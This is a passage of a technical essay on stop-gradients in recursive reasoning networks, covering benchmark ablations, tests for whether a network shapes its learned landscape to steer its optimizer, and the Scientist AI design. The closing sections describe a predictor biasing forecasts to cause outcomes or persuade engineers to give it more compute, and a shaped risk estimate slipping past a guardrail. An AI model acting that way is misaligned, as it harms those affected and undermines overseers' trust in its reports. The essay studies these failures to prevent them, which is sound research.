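| 15 | 15 | 47.4% |
| 15 | 10 | 43.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 42.7% |

On ARC-AGI-1, cutting the gradient through the first 5 steps removed most of the benefit of using 15 steps instead of 8. These scores come from repeated tests of single trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On Sudoku-Extreme, cutting the gradient through the first 7 of 21 steps made the same type of model easier to train.

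### Detaching between segments

Detaching the state between segments seems to reduce capability much less. *Less is More* cites an analysis of HRM by ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, in which deep supervision over several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The recursion inside each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. HRM detaches its state between segments, so a network can gain a lot from repeated refinement even when no gradient passes from one segment to another.

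The analysis varied the number of supervised segments but not the stop-gradient. Measuring how much detaching reduces capability would require training the same network with the gradient connected across segments, which takes far more memory.

Maze-Hard, which tests finding the shortest path through a large maze, allows an indirect comparison. *Random Recursive Models* trained a solver by backpropagating through one run of 16 steps, without segments. It solved 82.9% of the mazes, or 87.1% when run for 24 steps, while TRM had scored 85.3% with detached segments. On Sudoku-Extreme, the same approach without deep supervision memorized the training puzzles and did poorly on new ones. The two models differ in other ways, but these results show no sign that detaching segments greatly reduces accuracy.

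### Eight gradient lengths on one task

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of gradient length. Its solver has a slow state and a fast state, like HRM, but uses one network to update both. Each segment has four cycles of two fast updates and one slow update, for a total of 12 network calls. The eight runs differed only in how many cycles the gradient covered and whether it covered one or both fast updates in each of those cycles.

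The task was to recover the missing operators in an arithmetic expression from its numbers and its final value. The longest expressions have 4⁷, or 16,384, possible combinations of operators. In training, the final values ranged from 0 to 101. The solver was then tested on new expressions, both within this range and with values from 102 to 201:

| Cycles with a gradient | Fast updates with a gradient, per cycle | Total calls with a gradient | Values 0–101 | Values 102–201, end of training | Values 102–201, best checkpoint |
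|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.35% | 13.87% | 19.67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 99.54% | 7.93% | 20.91% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.60% | 8.80% | 17.88% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 99.31% | 65.53% | 68.54% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 98.12% | 23.71% | 28.61% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.34% | 71.16% | 71.16% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 95.92% | 47.46% | 50.98% |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 89.08% | 59.88% | 60.88% |

The row with two calls corresponds to HRM's scheme and the row with three calls to TRM's.

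Two settings with a gradient through six calls performed very differently on larger values. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compare a final score of 71.16% for one with 17.88% for the other, but the second figure is from that run's best checkpoint, chosen using the same large-value problems. That run ended at 8.80%. They also report that the winning setting led the runner-up by 2.62 points, again comparing a final score with a best checkpoint. The lead between final scores is 5.63 points.

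They conclude that an intermediate gradient length is best. But the results don't form a smooth peak, and they ran each setting only once, with the same random seed throughout. In one run, accuracy on larger values fell from 17.88% to 8.80% between the last two evaluations, so a single score can be quite unreliable. All eight runs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some gradient lengths better than others.

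A coarser pattern is more convincing. Every setting with fewer than six calls in the gradient ended below 24% on larger values, and every setting with more than six ended above 47%. The short gradients did very well on familiar values, so their weakness was in generalizing to new ones. The full gradient, through all 12 calls, gave the worst result on familiar values. Even this gradient covered only one segment, because all eight runs detached the state between segments.

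### Truncation and the amount of data

Another solver with a very short gradient also generalized poorly when trained on little data. Hakimi's network, which reached 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme, had trained on 3.8 million different puzzles, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026). When Glass, Zhang and Swoboda retrained it on the 1,000 puzzles that TRM uses, it fitted them almost perfectly but solved only 20.5% of the test puzzles at its best checkpoint, compared with 88.3% for TRM.

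With the full training set, the solver from the arithmetic study reached 98.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, only slightly better than Hakimi's result. So a short gradient may reduce accuracy only a little when data are plentiful but a lot when they are scarce. The evidence is weak because the solvers differ in many respects, and Hakimi's settings may not suit a small training set.

Overfitting also has other causes. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging that stabilizes their own solver, with the gradient still covering seven calls, it solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles.

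### Short-horizon bias

One reason to expect a cost is short-horizon bias, which means that training favours steps that help immediately over steps that would help more later. Consider a bowl that is ten times as steep in one direction as in the other:

E(u, v) = (u² + 10v²)/2

The right answer is (0, 0), and the candidate starts at (10, 1), where the energy is 55. Suppose training can rescale the landscape separately for each step, which has the same effect as choosing the step size. Two possible plans are:

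| Plan | Step sizes | Energy after one step | Energy after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.18, then 0.18 | 36.8 | 24.7 |
| Coordinated | 0.1, then 1 | 40.5 | 0 |

The coordinated plan first removes the error in the steep direction, then takes a large step that would have raised the energy sharply if taken first. Training with a loss after each step and the state detached between steps favours the greedy plan, because its energy after the first step is lower (36.8 versus 40.5). A gradient from the final energy through both steps would favour the coordinated plan.

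This coordination is harmless, since rescaling the bowl doesn't move its lowest point. But the stop-gradient blocks it along with the harmful kind, because both depend on crediting an early step for what happens later.

Hakimi cites a similar problem as a reason to apply the loss only to the last step. Deep supervision rewards a network for being right early, which might discourage states that look wrong but help the search. Hakimi's maze solver seemed to find any path first and then improve it, a strategy that deep supervision might have discouraged. The paper has no systematic ablations to test this, and the early steps of its own model rarely receive any gradient for preparing the later ones.

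Other solvers make most of their progress early. On the Game of Life, where a solver predicts how a grid of cells will develop, Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after three to five segments and that continuing to 24 brought no benefit. On ARC-AGI-1, *Random Recursive Models* reached 45.8% with two segments and 47.4% with 32. Both solvers have a loss after every segment, which may have trained them to answer early, or the tasks may not need more steps.

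Sudoku shows that such a loss doesn't rule out slow improvement. The solver of Glass and colleagues trained with at most 16 segments, but its accuracy kept rising when it ran for longer:

| Segments at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

### Information that only later steps use

A second likely cost concerns scratch information, which a step stores for later steps to use. Suppose a clue c, equal to 1 or −1, is visible only during the first step, and the second step has to report it. The first step writes m = wc plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second step answers vm. The average squared error is

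(vw − 1)² + 0.01v²

With a stop-gradient on m, the loss can train v but not w. If w starts at 0.1, the best value of v is 5 and the error is 0.5, because the second step has to amplify a weak signal and amplifies the noise with it. Without the stop-gradient, training can also increase w, and at w = 1 the error is 0.01.

A later step can learn to read whatever an earlier step writes, but nothing trains the earlier step to write it more clearly. Sharing weights between the steps doesn't help, because no step reads what the last one writes before the loss is computed. A local target for m would solve this, but choosing one requires knowing in advance what the network should store.

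TRM's working state is this kind of scratch space. In *Less is More*, a version with a single state for both the answer and the working scored 71.9%, compared with 87.4% for the version with two. With a one-step gradient, an update to the working state gets credit only for its effect on the answer update that immediately follows. The longer gradient can train six updates to build on one another. This difference probably explains part of the 31-point drop, although the ablation can't separate its effect from that of short-horizon bias.

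Glass and colleagues' solver depends on scratch information even more clearly. It has a single state of 512 channels, each blending new outputs into its old value at its own rate. The fastest channels hold only the latest output, while the slowest average over about 49 calls. Only the slower half is decoded into the answer, so the faster half can affect the loss only through later calls.

Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 86.9% when the decoder could read every channel. Requiring information to pass through later calls therefore seems to help, and the seven-call gradient trains the fast channels to supply that information. With a stop-gradient after every call, nothing would train those channels to hold useful information.

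The remedy has a more fundamental difficulty than a shortage of memory or data. Training a step to store a clue rewards it for its effect on later steps, and so does training it to steer them. Designers could let the gradient through the memory and block it only through the candidate answer, but what a step writes into memory can also influence where later steps go. The Sudoku solver that combined denoising targets with gradients through four steps at a time reached 99.90% with a compromise of this kind.

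### Language models and test-time learning

There is less evidence from larger models. Shing and colleagues trained a looped language model without any gradient between loops, and it showed no visible loss of capability, at least on short texts.

For networks that update their weights at test time, the closest comparison is first-order MAML, which matched full MAML at image recognition despite its stop-gradient. But neither handling short texts nor recognizing objects from five pictures requires a long series of intermediate results, so these tests are weak evidence of how the remedy affects tasks where scratch information matters most.

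### Randomizing the schedule

A different compromise keeps some of the gradient between steps but makes it harder for the network to rely on an exact schedule. In the one-dimensional bowl with a = 1, a right answer of 1 and a step size of 0.1 unless stated otherwise, different training schedules give these lowest points:

| Training runs | Learned lowest point b |
|---|---|
| One step | 10 |
| Ten steps | 1.54 |
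| One and ten steps, equally often | 1.73 |
| 21 steps | 1.12 |
| 15 or 21 steps, with step sizes of 0.08 or 0.1 | 1.23 |
| Four detached segments of 21 steps, with a loss after each | 1.03 |

Adding ten-step runs to one-step runs moves b from 10 to 1.73. But training on ten-step runs alone would be slightly better, because the one-step runs still pull b towards 10. Mixing shorter runs and smaller steps into 21-step training also makes b slightly worse. So for this bowl, the length of the run matters more than its randomness. Detached segments help because the later ones start close to the right answer and would overshoot it if b were too large.

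Randomization has a stronger effect if training can also change the steepness. In one step, a bowl with steepness a covers a fraction 1 − r of the distance to its lowest point, where r = 1 − 0.1a. In ten steps, it covers 1 − r¹⁰. These fractions must be equal for both runs to end on the right answer, so r = r¹⁰. The only usable solution is r = 0, which gives a = 10 and b = 1. Training can therefore satisfy every schedule by putting the lowest point in the right place, but only if the landscape is flexible enough. Otherwise the result is a compromise between schedules.

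The measured benefits have been modest. Glass and colleagues randomly varied how quickly the channels update, so that the slowest averaged over anywhere from 13 to 343 calls. Final accuracy was 91.2% with this variation and 90.7% without it. Training was also more stable with the variation, with accuracy falling 0.9 points from its peak by the end of training, compared with 2.3 points without it.

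### Energy-Based Reasoners

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (November 2026) combines most of these compromises in a model that descends a learned energy. The candidate is a hidden state, and a separate part of the network decodes it into an answer. On Sudoku-Extreme, training works as follows:

1. Start from a random hidden state.
2. Choose the number of descent steps at random, from 7 to 15 in the first segment and from 15 to 21 in later ones. Choose a step size between 200 and 250. (These numbers are large only because of the scale of the learned energy.)
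3. Descend the energy, adding noise before each step and rescaling the state after it.
4. Decode the last seven states, compare each with the right answer, and send the gradient back through those seven steps.
5. Detach the state and begin the next segment, up to a total of four, unless the state has almost stopped changing.

The model has 1.8 million parameters. It solved 99.4% of the test puzzles in a single run, and 99.9% when the lowest-energy answer from five runs was used. It was trained with at most four segments but continued to improve with more at test time.

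The ablations give some idea of where this performance comes from. Each score is for one run per puzzle and one training seed:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 98.96% |
| Fixed step size in training | 97.59% |
| Learned stopping rule instead of the convergence loss | 92.42% |
| Directly learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% |

Randomizing the step size added about 1.4 points. The ablations don't vary the number of steps the gradient covers (seven), so they can't show how much accuracy depends on it.

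The convergence loss trains the state to settle when its decoded answer is right and to keep moving when the answer is wrong. This is the model's closest equivalent to a local target for the slope, since it favors a flat landscape at correct answers and a sloping one elsewhere. But the loss also determines when training stops working on a puzzle. Replacing it with a learned stopping rule recovered most of the accuracy lost without it, so much of its benefit may come from stopping at the right time.

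Landscape shaping remains possible in this design. Within the last seven steps, an early step still gets credit for its effect on later ones, and the loss applies to decoded answers and convergence but not to the energy. The energy nevertheless became a good guide to correctness on Sudoku. Solved puzzles ended at lower energies than unsolved ones, and choosing the run with the lowest energy was almost as good as choosing with knowledge of the right answer.

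The maze results were less reassuring. With the form of energy used for the other tasks, the network learned to give negative energy to cells on the path, so a long detour could have lower energy than a shorter path. Detached segments and a random number of steps hadn't ensured that low energy meant a short path, so the designers had to build part of that relationship into the form of the energy. They required every cell's contribution to be positive, after which path cells had higher energy than open ones.

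### Recovering accuracy at test time

Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable without changing the training gradient. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to the hidden state of trained TRMs before each segment. They ran each puzzle up to 100 times and chose an answer using the part of TRM already trained to predict whether its current answer is correct. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.28% to 98.75%.

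Many of TRM's failures were runs that had become stuck. On one puzzle that the ordinary TRM couldn't solve, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same wrong region of hidden states, while the other eight escaped and found the answer. On a collection of pencil puzzles, one run with 100 times as many segments raised accuracy from 62.6% to only 69.4%, while 100 separate runs of the usual length raised it to 89.8%.

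This kind of search suits a system with stop-gradients because it uses more computation without rewarding early steps for their effect on later ones. However, it relies on a learned score to choose the answer, and trying more candidates creates more opportunities for errors in that score to lead to a wrong choice. Sghaier and colleagues found little sign of this on validation puzzles, where accuracy was at most 1.4 points lower than it would have been with perfect selection. But their TRMs had trained with the seven-call gradient on Sudoku, so the experiment doesn't show whether search could make up the much larger loss from a one-step gradient. Adding noise to a network's hidden state may not help if the network never learned to store the information that a puzzle requires.

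## Tests for whether a network steers its optimizer

Accuracy alone can't show whether a network steers its optimizer, because a shaped landscape can give better answers than an honest one. This can happen even when the answer is a single probability. Suppose the evidence makes a statement 90% likely. Let the candidate y be the statement's log-odds, so that the corresponding probability is

s(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

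and let a fixed optimizer descend the landscape

E(y) = log(1 + e^y) − qy

The slope is s(y) − q, so the lowest point is at a probability of q. Starting from 50% with a step size of 1, two such landscapes give these results:

| Landscape | Lowest point q | After 10 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Shaped | 98.9% | 90% | 95% |

The shaped landscape is exactly right after ten steps, so whole-trajectory training with ten steps would favour it.

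A test for steering has to show that the landscape is wrong by some outside standard and that the error helps the optimizer reach the rewarded answer. To say anything about the remedy, it also has to show that the gradient between steps caused the error. Six tests each cover part of this:

| What the test varies | Honest landscape | Shaped landscape | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or size of steps | Answers improve or settle | Answers get worse outside the training schedule | Imperfect objective, unstable step size |
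| Optimizer | Different optimizers agree | Only the training optimizer does well | Optimizers find different valleys |
| Starting point | The right answer stays put | The right answer drifts away | Several right answers, unfamiliar starting states |
| Standard of comparison (an exact posterior) | The lowest point matches it | The lowest point misses it in a way that helps the training run | Too little training or capacity |
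| One early step, replaced by an honest one | The final answer stays as good or improves | The early value becomes truer but the final answer gets worse | Harmless coordination between steps |
| Gradient between steps during training | Little effect on the landscape | More distortion with the gradient than without it | Different accuracy, unsuitable learning rate, chance |

### Running the optimizer for longer

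Running extra steps reveals the shaped landscape in the example, but a landscape can fail this test even if no gradient passed through the optimizer. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) trained image energies by maximum likelihood, with a stop-gradient on the samples. The samples were drawn by gradient descent with random noise added at each step. After 100 steps from noise, they looked realistic, but much longer runs produced oversaturated images with far lower energy than the real ones. Earlier models had the same fault.

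Each update depends on where the short run ends, so training can fit the energy to that run even when no gradient passes through it. After maximum-likelihood training, low energy therefore reliably indicates resemblance to the data only if the sampler got close to its long-run behaviour during training. Nijkamp and colleagues achieved this with 500 steps per update, starting points saved from earlier updates, and carefully tuned noise.

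In a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) treated a sampler with a fixed starting distribution and a fixed number of steps as an image generator in its own right. It could also reconstruct images and blend between them. This is a reasonable use of the network, but the network's energy is then part of the generator and doesn't describe the data.

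Test-time training is a more striking example. Some recent models have a layer containing a small network f that keeps learning while the model reads its input. For each piece of input, the model computes a key k and a value v, and an inner optimizer changes f so that f(k) fits v better. The layer then applies f to a third quantity, the query. The usual explanation is that f memorizes which values belong to which keys.

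Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, gave trained models extra inner steps. The fit between keys and values improved, but performance got worse, both at modelling language and at generating new views of a scene. They then retrained models from scratch with the inner optimizer running in reverse, so that it made the fit worse:

| Task | Normal | Reversed |
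|---|---|---|
| Language (perplexity, lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| New views of a scene (decibels, higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 |
| Image classification | 79.34% | 79.61% |

These models work about equally well whether the optimizer minimizes the inner loss or maximizes it. A sign change explains this result more simply than landscape shaping does. The inner loss is the negative dot product of f(k) and v, so reversing the optimizer has the same effect as changing the sign of v. Training on the final task determines v, so the network can learn values with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and they attribute the harm from extra steps to a mismatch between training and use.

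The experiment shows that the name of an inner objective can be a poor guide to what the optimizer contributes. But nothing outside the network determines what the keys and values should be, so they cannot be false.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. The Sudoku model in *Energy-Based Reasoners* kept improving when run for longer than in training, but the method's original energy for mazes could favour detours. Convergence is even less informative if training rewards it directly, as the added losses of Es'kin and Smorkalov do, because such losses would help a network pass a convergence test regardless of what its equilibrium means.

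### Changing the starting point or the optimizer

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a network path-independent if its long-run behaviour is the same from any starting state. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path-independent because it approaches 1 from any starting point, but x → x + 1 is not, because its result depends on the starting point and the number of steps.

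Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, works as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs from its usual starting state.
2. Swap the two final states, so that each becomes the starting state for the other input.
3. Run the network again.
4. For each input, calculate the cosine similarity between the old and new final states, and average the results.

A score of 1 means that the final states point in the same direction. To check the measure, Anil and colleagues also searched for starting states that would lead each network as far as possible from its usual final state. The tests used mazes and bit strings larger than those in training:

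| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start found | Accuracy from that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Bit strings, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Bit strings, path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |

Training also changed how path-independent the networks were. Anil and colleagues retrained twelve of the bit-string networks, either starting half the examples from random noise or varying the number of steps. Both changes made the networks more path-independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalizing path independence made them less path-independent and less accurate on those strings. All twelve had been trained with backpropagation through every step, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily tie a network to one starting point or number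 of steps.

Another test is to change the optimizer. One maze network was right 99.98% of the time with ordinary repeated steps and 99.97% with Broyden's method, which estimates slopes to find a fixed point faster. Each method ended in a different repeating cycle of states. So neither agreement between optimizers nor path independence requires convergence to a single point.

Path independence is different from honesty. Both landscapes in the 90% example are path-independent, since from any starting point one leads to 90% and the other to 98.9%. An honest landscape with two correct answers would be path-dependent. The score can also miss errors in size, because cosine similarity compares only directions.

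Landscape shaping is easier to detect when the optimizer starts at the right answer. If that answer is 90%, ten steps on an unshaped landscape leave the candidate there, while ten steps on a shaped one move it to about 94%. This test requires knowing the right answer, but so does any other test of whether a landscape is correct.

### Two studies of HRM

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* includes something close to this last test. On the hard Sudokus that HRM was trained for, the answer stayed the same once it was right, as assumed in the fixed-point argument for HRM's one-step gradient. On very easy ones, with only a row or a single cell missing, the answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. HRM sometimes solved a puzzle and then changed the correct answer, and it could fail when only one cell was empty.

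A lack of easy training examples seems to cause these failures. Adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle eliminated them and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. The gradient still covered only one step, so changing the training data was enough to fix the problem.

The same study argues that HRM guesses. Averaged over many puzzles, its loss falls smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle it usually stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly to zero. Some hidden states attract the network even though they decode to wrong answers. In one example, the starting state determined whether HRM went to the right attractor or a wrong one. The wrong attractor was also a shallow minimum of the number of broken Sudoku rules.

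A search that the network doesn't steer can get stuck in the same way, so getting stuck isn't evidence of steering. HRM has no fixed optimizer and no separate landscape, because training determines the whole update. According to the study, it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes the number of broken rules. All of the study's HRM models used the one-step gradient, so the results can't show what a gradient through more steps would change.

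Rodrigues and Kang (2026) did make that comparison in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They trained two HRMs on Sudoku with the same data, settings and random seed. One used the one-step gradient, and the other backpropagated through every update in a segment. Both detached the state between segments, so neither was trained through the whole trajectory.

For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They encoded the state, set 50 features to zero, decoded the result and let HRM continue. The table shows the change in the percentage of cells that HRM filled correctly:

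| Training gradient | Without the 50 top-ranked features | Without 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −1.59 points | −1.37 points |
| Every update in a segment | −29.64 points | −29.63 points |

The difference between the models is large, but it isn't clear what it measures. If the model relied mainly on the top features, removing them should do more damage than removing random ones. The autoencoder may have copied the state imperfectly, and that error may have caused most of the damage regardless of which features were removed.

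An earlier analysis in the same paper supports this suspicion. In an autoencoder for the published HRM, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. A random choice of 50 from the full set would include about 44 of these. Removing 32 features also reduced accuracy by about 12 points, while removing 50 reduced it by less than 4. The comparison of gradients used different autoencoders, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

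Even if the features themselves caused the damage, that would only show that later steps depend on the state they receive, as they do in any refinement system. Steering also requires an early state to be false, or worse by its own standard, in a way that improves the final result. Rodrigues and Kang didn't measure whether this happened.

Some of their other experiments show influence between steps more directly. Replacing HRM's slow state with one from a different Sudoku moved the output towards that puzzle and reduced cell accuracy by about 60 points or more. Moving a later state to an earlier step of the same puzzle improved accuracy slightly, which would also happen with honest refinement.

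They also found that a simple linear readout of the state could predict which cells broke a rule with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions the readout used had no more effect than removing random ones. So anyone who finds something like an energy or an error count inside a network still has to check whether the network uses it.

### Checking the landscape against the truth

There seems to be no published study that directly tests whether a refinement network steers its optimizer, although one may exist. The portfolio experiments come closest in one respect, because they compared forecasts with real returns and found errors that moved the optimizer towards the rewarded choice. But their solver makes one decision from one set of forecasts, so they don't show how gradients between refinement steps affect steering. Studies of puzzle solvers that vary how many steps the gradient passes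 back through measure accuracy, not whether intermediate values are true.

When the posterior is known, a substitution test can show whether an error in the landscape is useful. In the 90% example, the shaped landscape gives an average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) of 0.325 after ten steps. Replacing it with the honest landscape raises the loss to 0.338, so the false lowest point was helping. If the error came from too little training, the replacement would usually lower the loss.

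Looking for an early step that accepts a worse local result is less reliable. This test would miss the shaped landscape, which involves no such sacrifice and moves faster towards 90% than the honest one for all ten steps. It can also flag harmless coordination, such as the earlier two-step plan for a bowl with one steep direction. A sacrifice is much better evidence if the early step also reports a value known to be false.

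### A proposed experiment

A problem with two coins can reward steering and is small enough to solve by hand. Let c and d be fair coins. Statement A is true 90% of the time if they differ and 10% if they match. The posterior for A is therefore 90% or 10% when both coins are visible, and 50% when only one is. Statement B is true half the time whatever the coins show, so its posterior is always 50%.

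The candidate holds the log-odds of A and B. At each step, the network reads the visible coins and the current candidate, and returns a value q for each statement. The fixed optimizer then changes each log-odds by q − s(y), as in the 90% example. It starts at 50% and takes ten steps, with a little random noise added to the candidate before each one so that the network can't store information in tiny changes. Each q should match an exact posterior, so an experimenter can check every step separately.

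The experiment has two conditions:

- **Open.** Both coins are visible at every step.
- **Split.** The network sees only c during the first five steps and only d during the last five.

In the split condition, an honest network cannot remember c, since the posteriors for both statements are 50% until d appears. But the network could store c in its answer for B, for example by giving 60% for heads and 40% for tails. This would raise the log loss on B by only 0.02 at that point. Later steps could then combine c with d, which could reduce the loss on A from 0.69 to as little as 0.33, and return B to 50%. Like the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues, this condition rewards the unwanted behaviour, so the absence of that behaviour would be informative.

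Five training schemes separate the effect of the target from that of the stop-gradient. The local target for q is simply whether the statement was true in that example, coded as 1 or 0. These outcomes average to the posterior, so the data provide correct slope targets without anyone calculating them. The predictions are:

| Training target | Gradient between steps | q for A in the open condition | Is c stored in B in the split condition? |
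|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Too extreme | Yes |
| Answer after every step | Yes | Too extreme | Yes |
| Answer after every step | No | Too extreme | No |
| Local target for q | Yes | Correct | Yes |
| Local target for q | No | Correct | No |

The first three schemes should make q too extreme in the open condition because honest values of 90% bring the answer to only 85% in ten steps. In the split condition, the stop-gradient matters even with local targets. The later outcomes are easier to predict when c is known, so a gradient through the candidate would reward early steps for storing c. The bowl could not show this effect because its slope targets gave the right landscape with or without a stop-gradient.

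All networks should have the same size, starting weights, data and number of updates, with at least 20 random seeds per scheme. Each scheme needs its own learning rate, chosen by its training loss on separate seeds. The experimenter should always keep the last checkpoint to avoid selecting by final accuracy. Two hand-written networks serve as further controls. One returns the exact posteriors and should pass every test. The other stores c in B, which the tests should detect.

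Three measurements would then be enough:

1. The difference between q and the exact posterior at each step.
2. The change in final log loss when exact posteriors replace the network's q, either for one step or for all ten.
3. The effect of flipping c on the answer for B after five steps. If there is one, the experimenter should also exchange only the B values between two runs with opposite c and the same d, and check whether the final answers for A change.

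The clearest evidence against the remedy would be networks with local targets and stop-gradients still storing c in B and using it later, consistently across seeds and by more than in the exact control. This would mean that training rewards influence between steps by a route that the stop-gradient doesn't block.

A second unfavourable result would be that networks with local targets don't store c even when the gradient is connected, although the hand-written network shows that they could. The stop-gradient would then be unnecessary even in a task designed to require it. Poor accuracy on A in the split condition would not count as steering. With the remedy, the answer's accuracy should stay near 50%, which is a large but expected loss.

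The experimenter could also add a separate memory value that nobody reads as a probability, and let the gradient pass through it but not through the answers. If the network stores c there and keeps B at 50%, it could recover most of the lost accuracy without giving false probabilities. If B still changes with c, even this partial connection between steps distorts the answers.

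## Stop-gradients in the Scientist AI design

The two-coin experiment checks each intermediate answer against an exact posterior. The Scientist AI's Predictor has the same kind of target on a far larger scale, and one suggested way to train it includes a stop-gradient. However, that stop-gradient separates beliefs about the past from predictions about the future, not one refinement step from the next.

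### One correct answer

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. The world model can also produce synthetic examples for the inference machine, so extra computing power can improve the answers even without new data. GFlowNets are one suggested training method, because a GFlowNet with zero loss samples with exactly the intended probabilities.

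The proposal calls for a training objective with a single solution, because if two answers to a question were equally good, a hidden process could choose the one whose effects it preferred. Such ties can occur when a question conditions on an event that has zero probability, since the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero. The system should reject these questions.

The 2026 safety paper turns this idea into a formal requirement. Let P be the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, and let Q be the Predictor, with Q(y|x) its probability for statement y in context x. Training must minimize an objective J with

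J(P) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Bengio and colleagues state what J has to satisfy but don't choose a particular loss.

### Predictions that change the world

Even a system that only makes predictions can have an incentive to influence events. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system announces a risk of 10%, but announcing 99% would cause a panic that makes failure 99% likely. Either announcement would be accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Training on outcomes observed after the announcement would therefore favour announcing 99%, even though this makes the bank far more likely to fail.

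Two rules in the 2026 paper remove this incentive. The first treats a released prediction as an intervention, meaning a change imposed on the world from outside. The Predictor learns to estimate, for example, how likely failure is if the system announces 99%, and no training signal may flow back through the announcement. A separate program, the Scaffold, selects what to release using explicit criteria that people can audit.

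The second rule bans any signal in the objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint that favours a Predictor because of the real or predicted consequences of deploying its answers. Both matter because, as Bengio (2025) explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a system that can model the world could work out how biased predictions might reduce its future errors, for example by persuading engineers to give it more computing power. Developers may still record what happens after deployment, but only as data for a later training run.

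Bengio and colleagues also define a formal property called consequence-invariance. It concerns swaps between future outcomes that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails on a future coin flip, with the past left unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if such a swap changes only the labels, so it can't favor a Predictor whose deployment leads to heads.

The strength of this protection depends on which swaps preserve the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the released prediction influences each move. Swapping left and right preserves the prior, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the point to the right at −3 must push it equally hard to the left at 3. It therefore can't steer the point to 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it to 0, which the swap leaves in place.

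### A stop-gradient between past and future

One way to follow the second rule, according to the 2026 paper, is to split the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the Predictor's answers about the dataset D, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it. Q_future contains its answers about later events, including the effects of deployment. Training fits the answers in Q_past to the data and makes those in Q_future consistent with them. The stop-gradient keeps losses on future predictions from changing the answers in Q_past.

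Here sg(Q_past) is a bootstrapped target, and J_past anchors it to the data. J_past contains no future predictions, so later estimates can't influence earlier ones through the targets, as they can in temporal-difference learning.

Shared parameters can still connect the two groups. Let p be a belief about the past that the data put at 0.6, and let f be a future prediction that should equal p. The loss is

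(p − 0.6)² + (f − p)²

with or without a stop-gradient on p in the second term. If the network can meet both targets, p and f are both 0.6 either way. If it can't, the result depends on why:

| Limitation of the network | p without stop-gradient | p with stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| f can't rise above 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One parameter sets both, and f is always 0.2 below p | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the stop-gradient protects the belief about the past from a weakness in the future prediction. In the second, training raises f toward p, but this also raises p, so the stop-gradient makes the belief worse. Parameter sharing is likely in practice because the construction assumes that past and future events follow the same causal mechanisms, which a network would probably represent with the same parameters. Bengio and colleagues write that they haven't yet analysed whether the construction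 satisfies formal consequence-invariance.

### Influence within a single answer

The two rules address only the influence that the system has through people's reactions, as when it announces a risk to the bank. They don't address the influence of one refinement step on the next. If a step moves a candidate from 50% to 60%, nobody outside the system sees the change, but the next step starts from 60%. Backpropagating a loss on fixed data through a hundred refinement steps uses no information about deployment, so it breaks neither rule. Consequence-invariance also allows it, because the definition describes a Predictor only by its answers to questions, not by how the network computes them.

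The requirement on J has the same gap. If J scores only the answer after ten steps, the shaped landscape in the earlier 90% example has zero loss on that question.

The distortion could matter for safety if the number of steps changes. For example, if an action has a true 10% probability of causing harm, a mirror image of the shaped landscape would give an estimate of 10% after ten steps but 5% after 25. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 7% would then block this action after ten steps but allow it after 25. The 2025 proposal includes extra run-time computation partly to handle unfamiliar questions and attacks, so J would have to cover every number of steps that the system might use.

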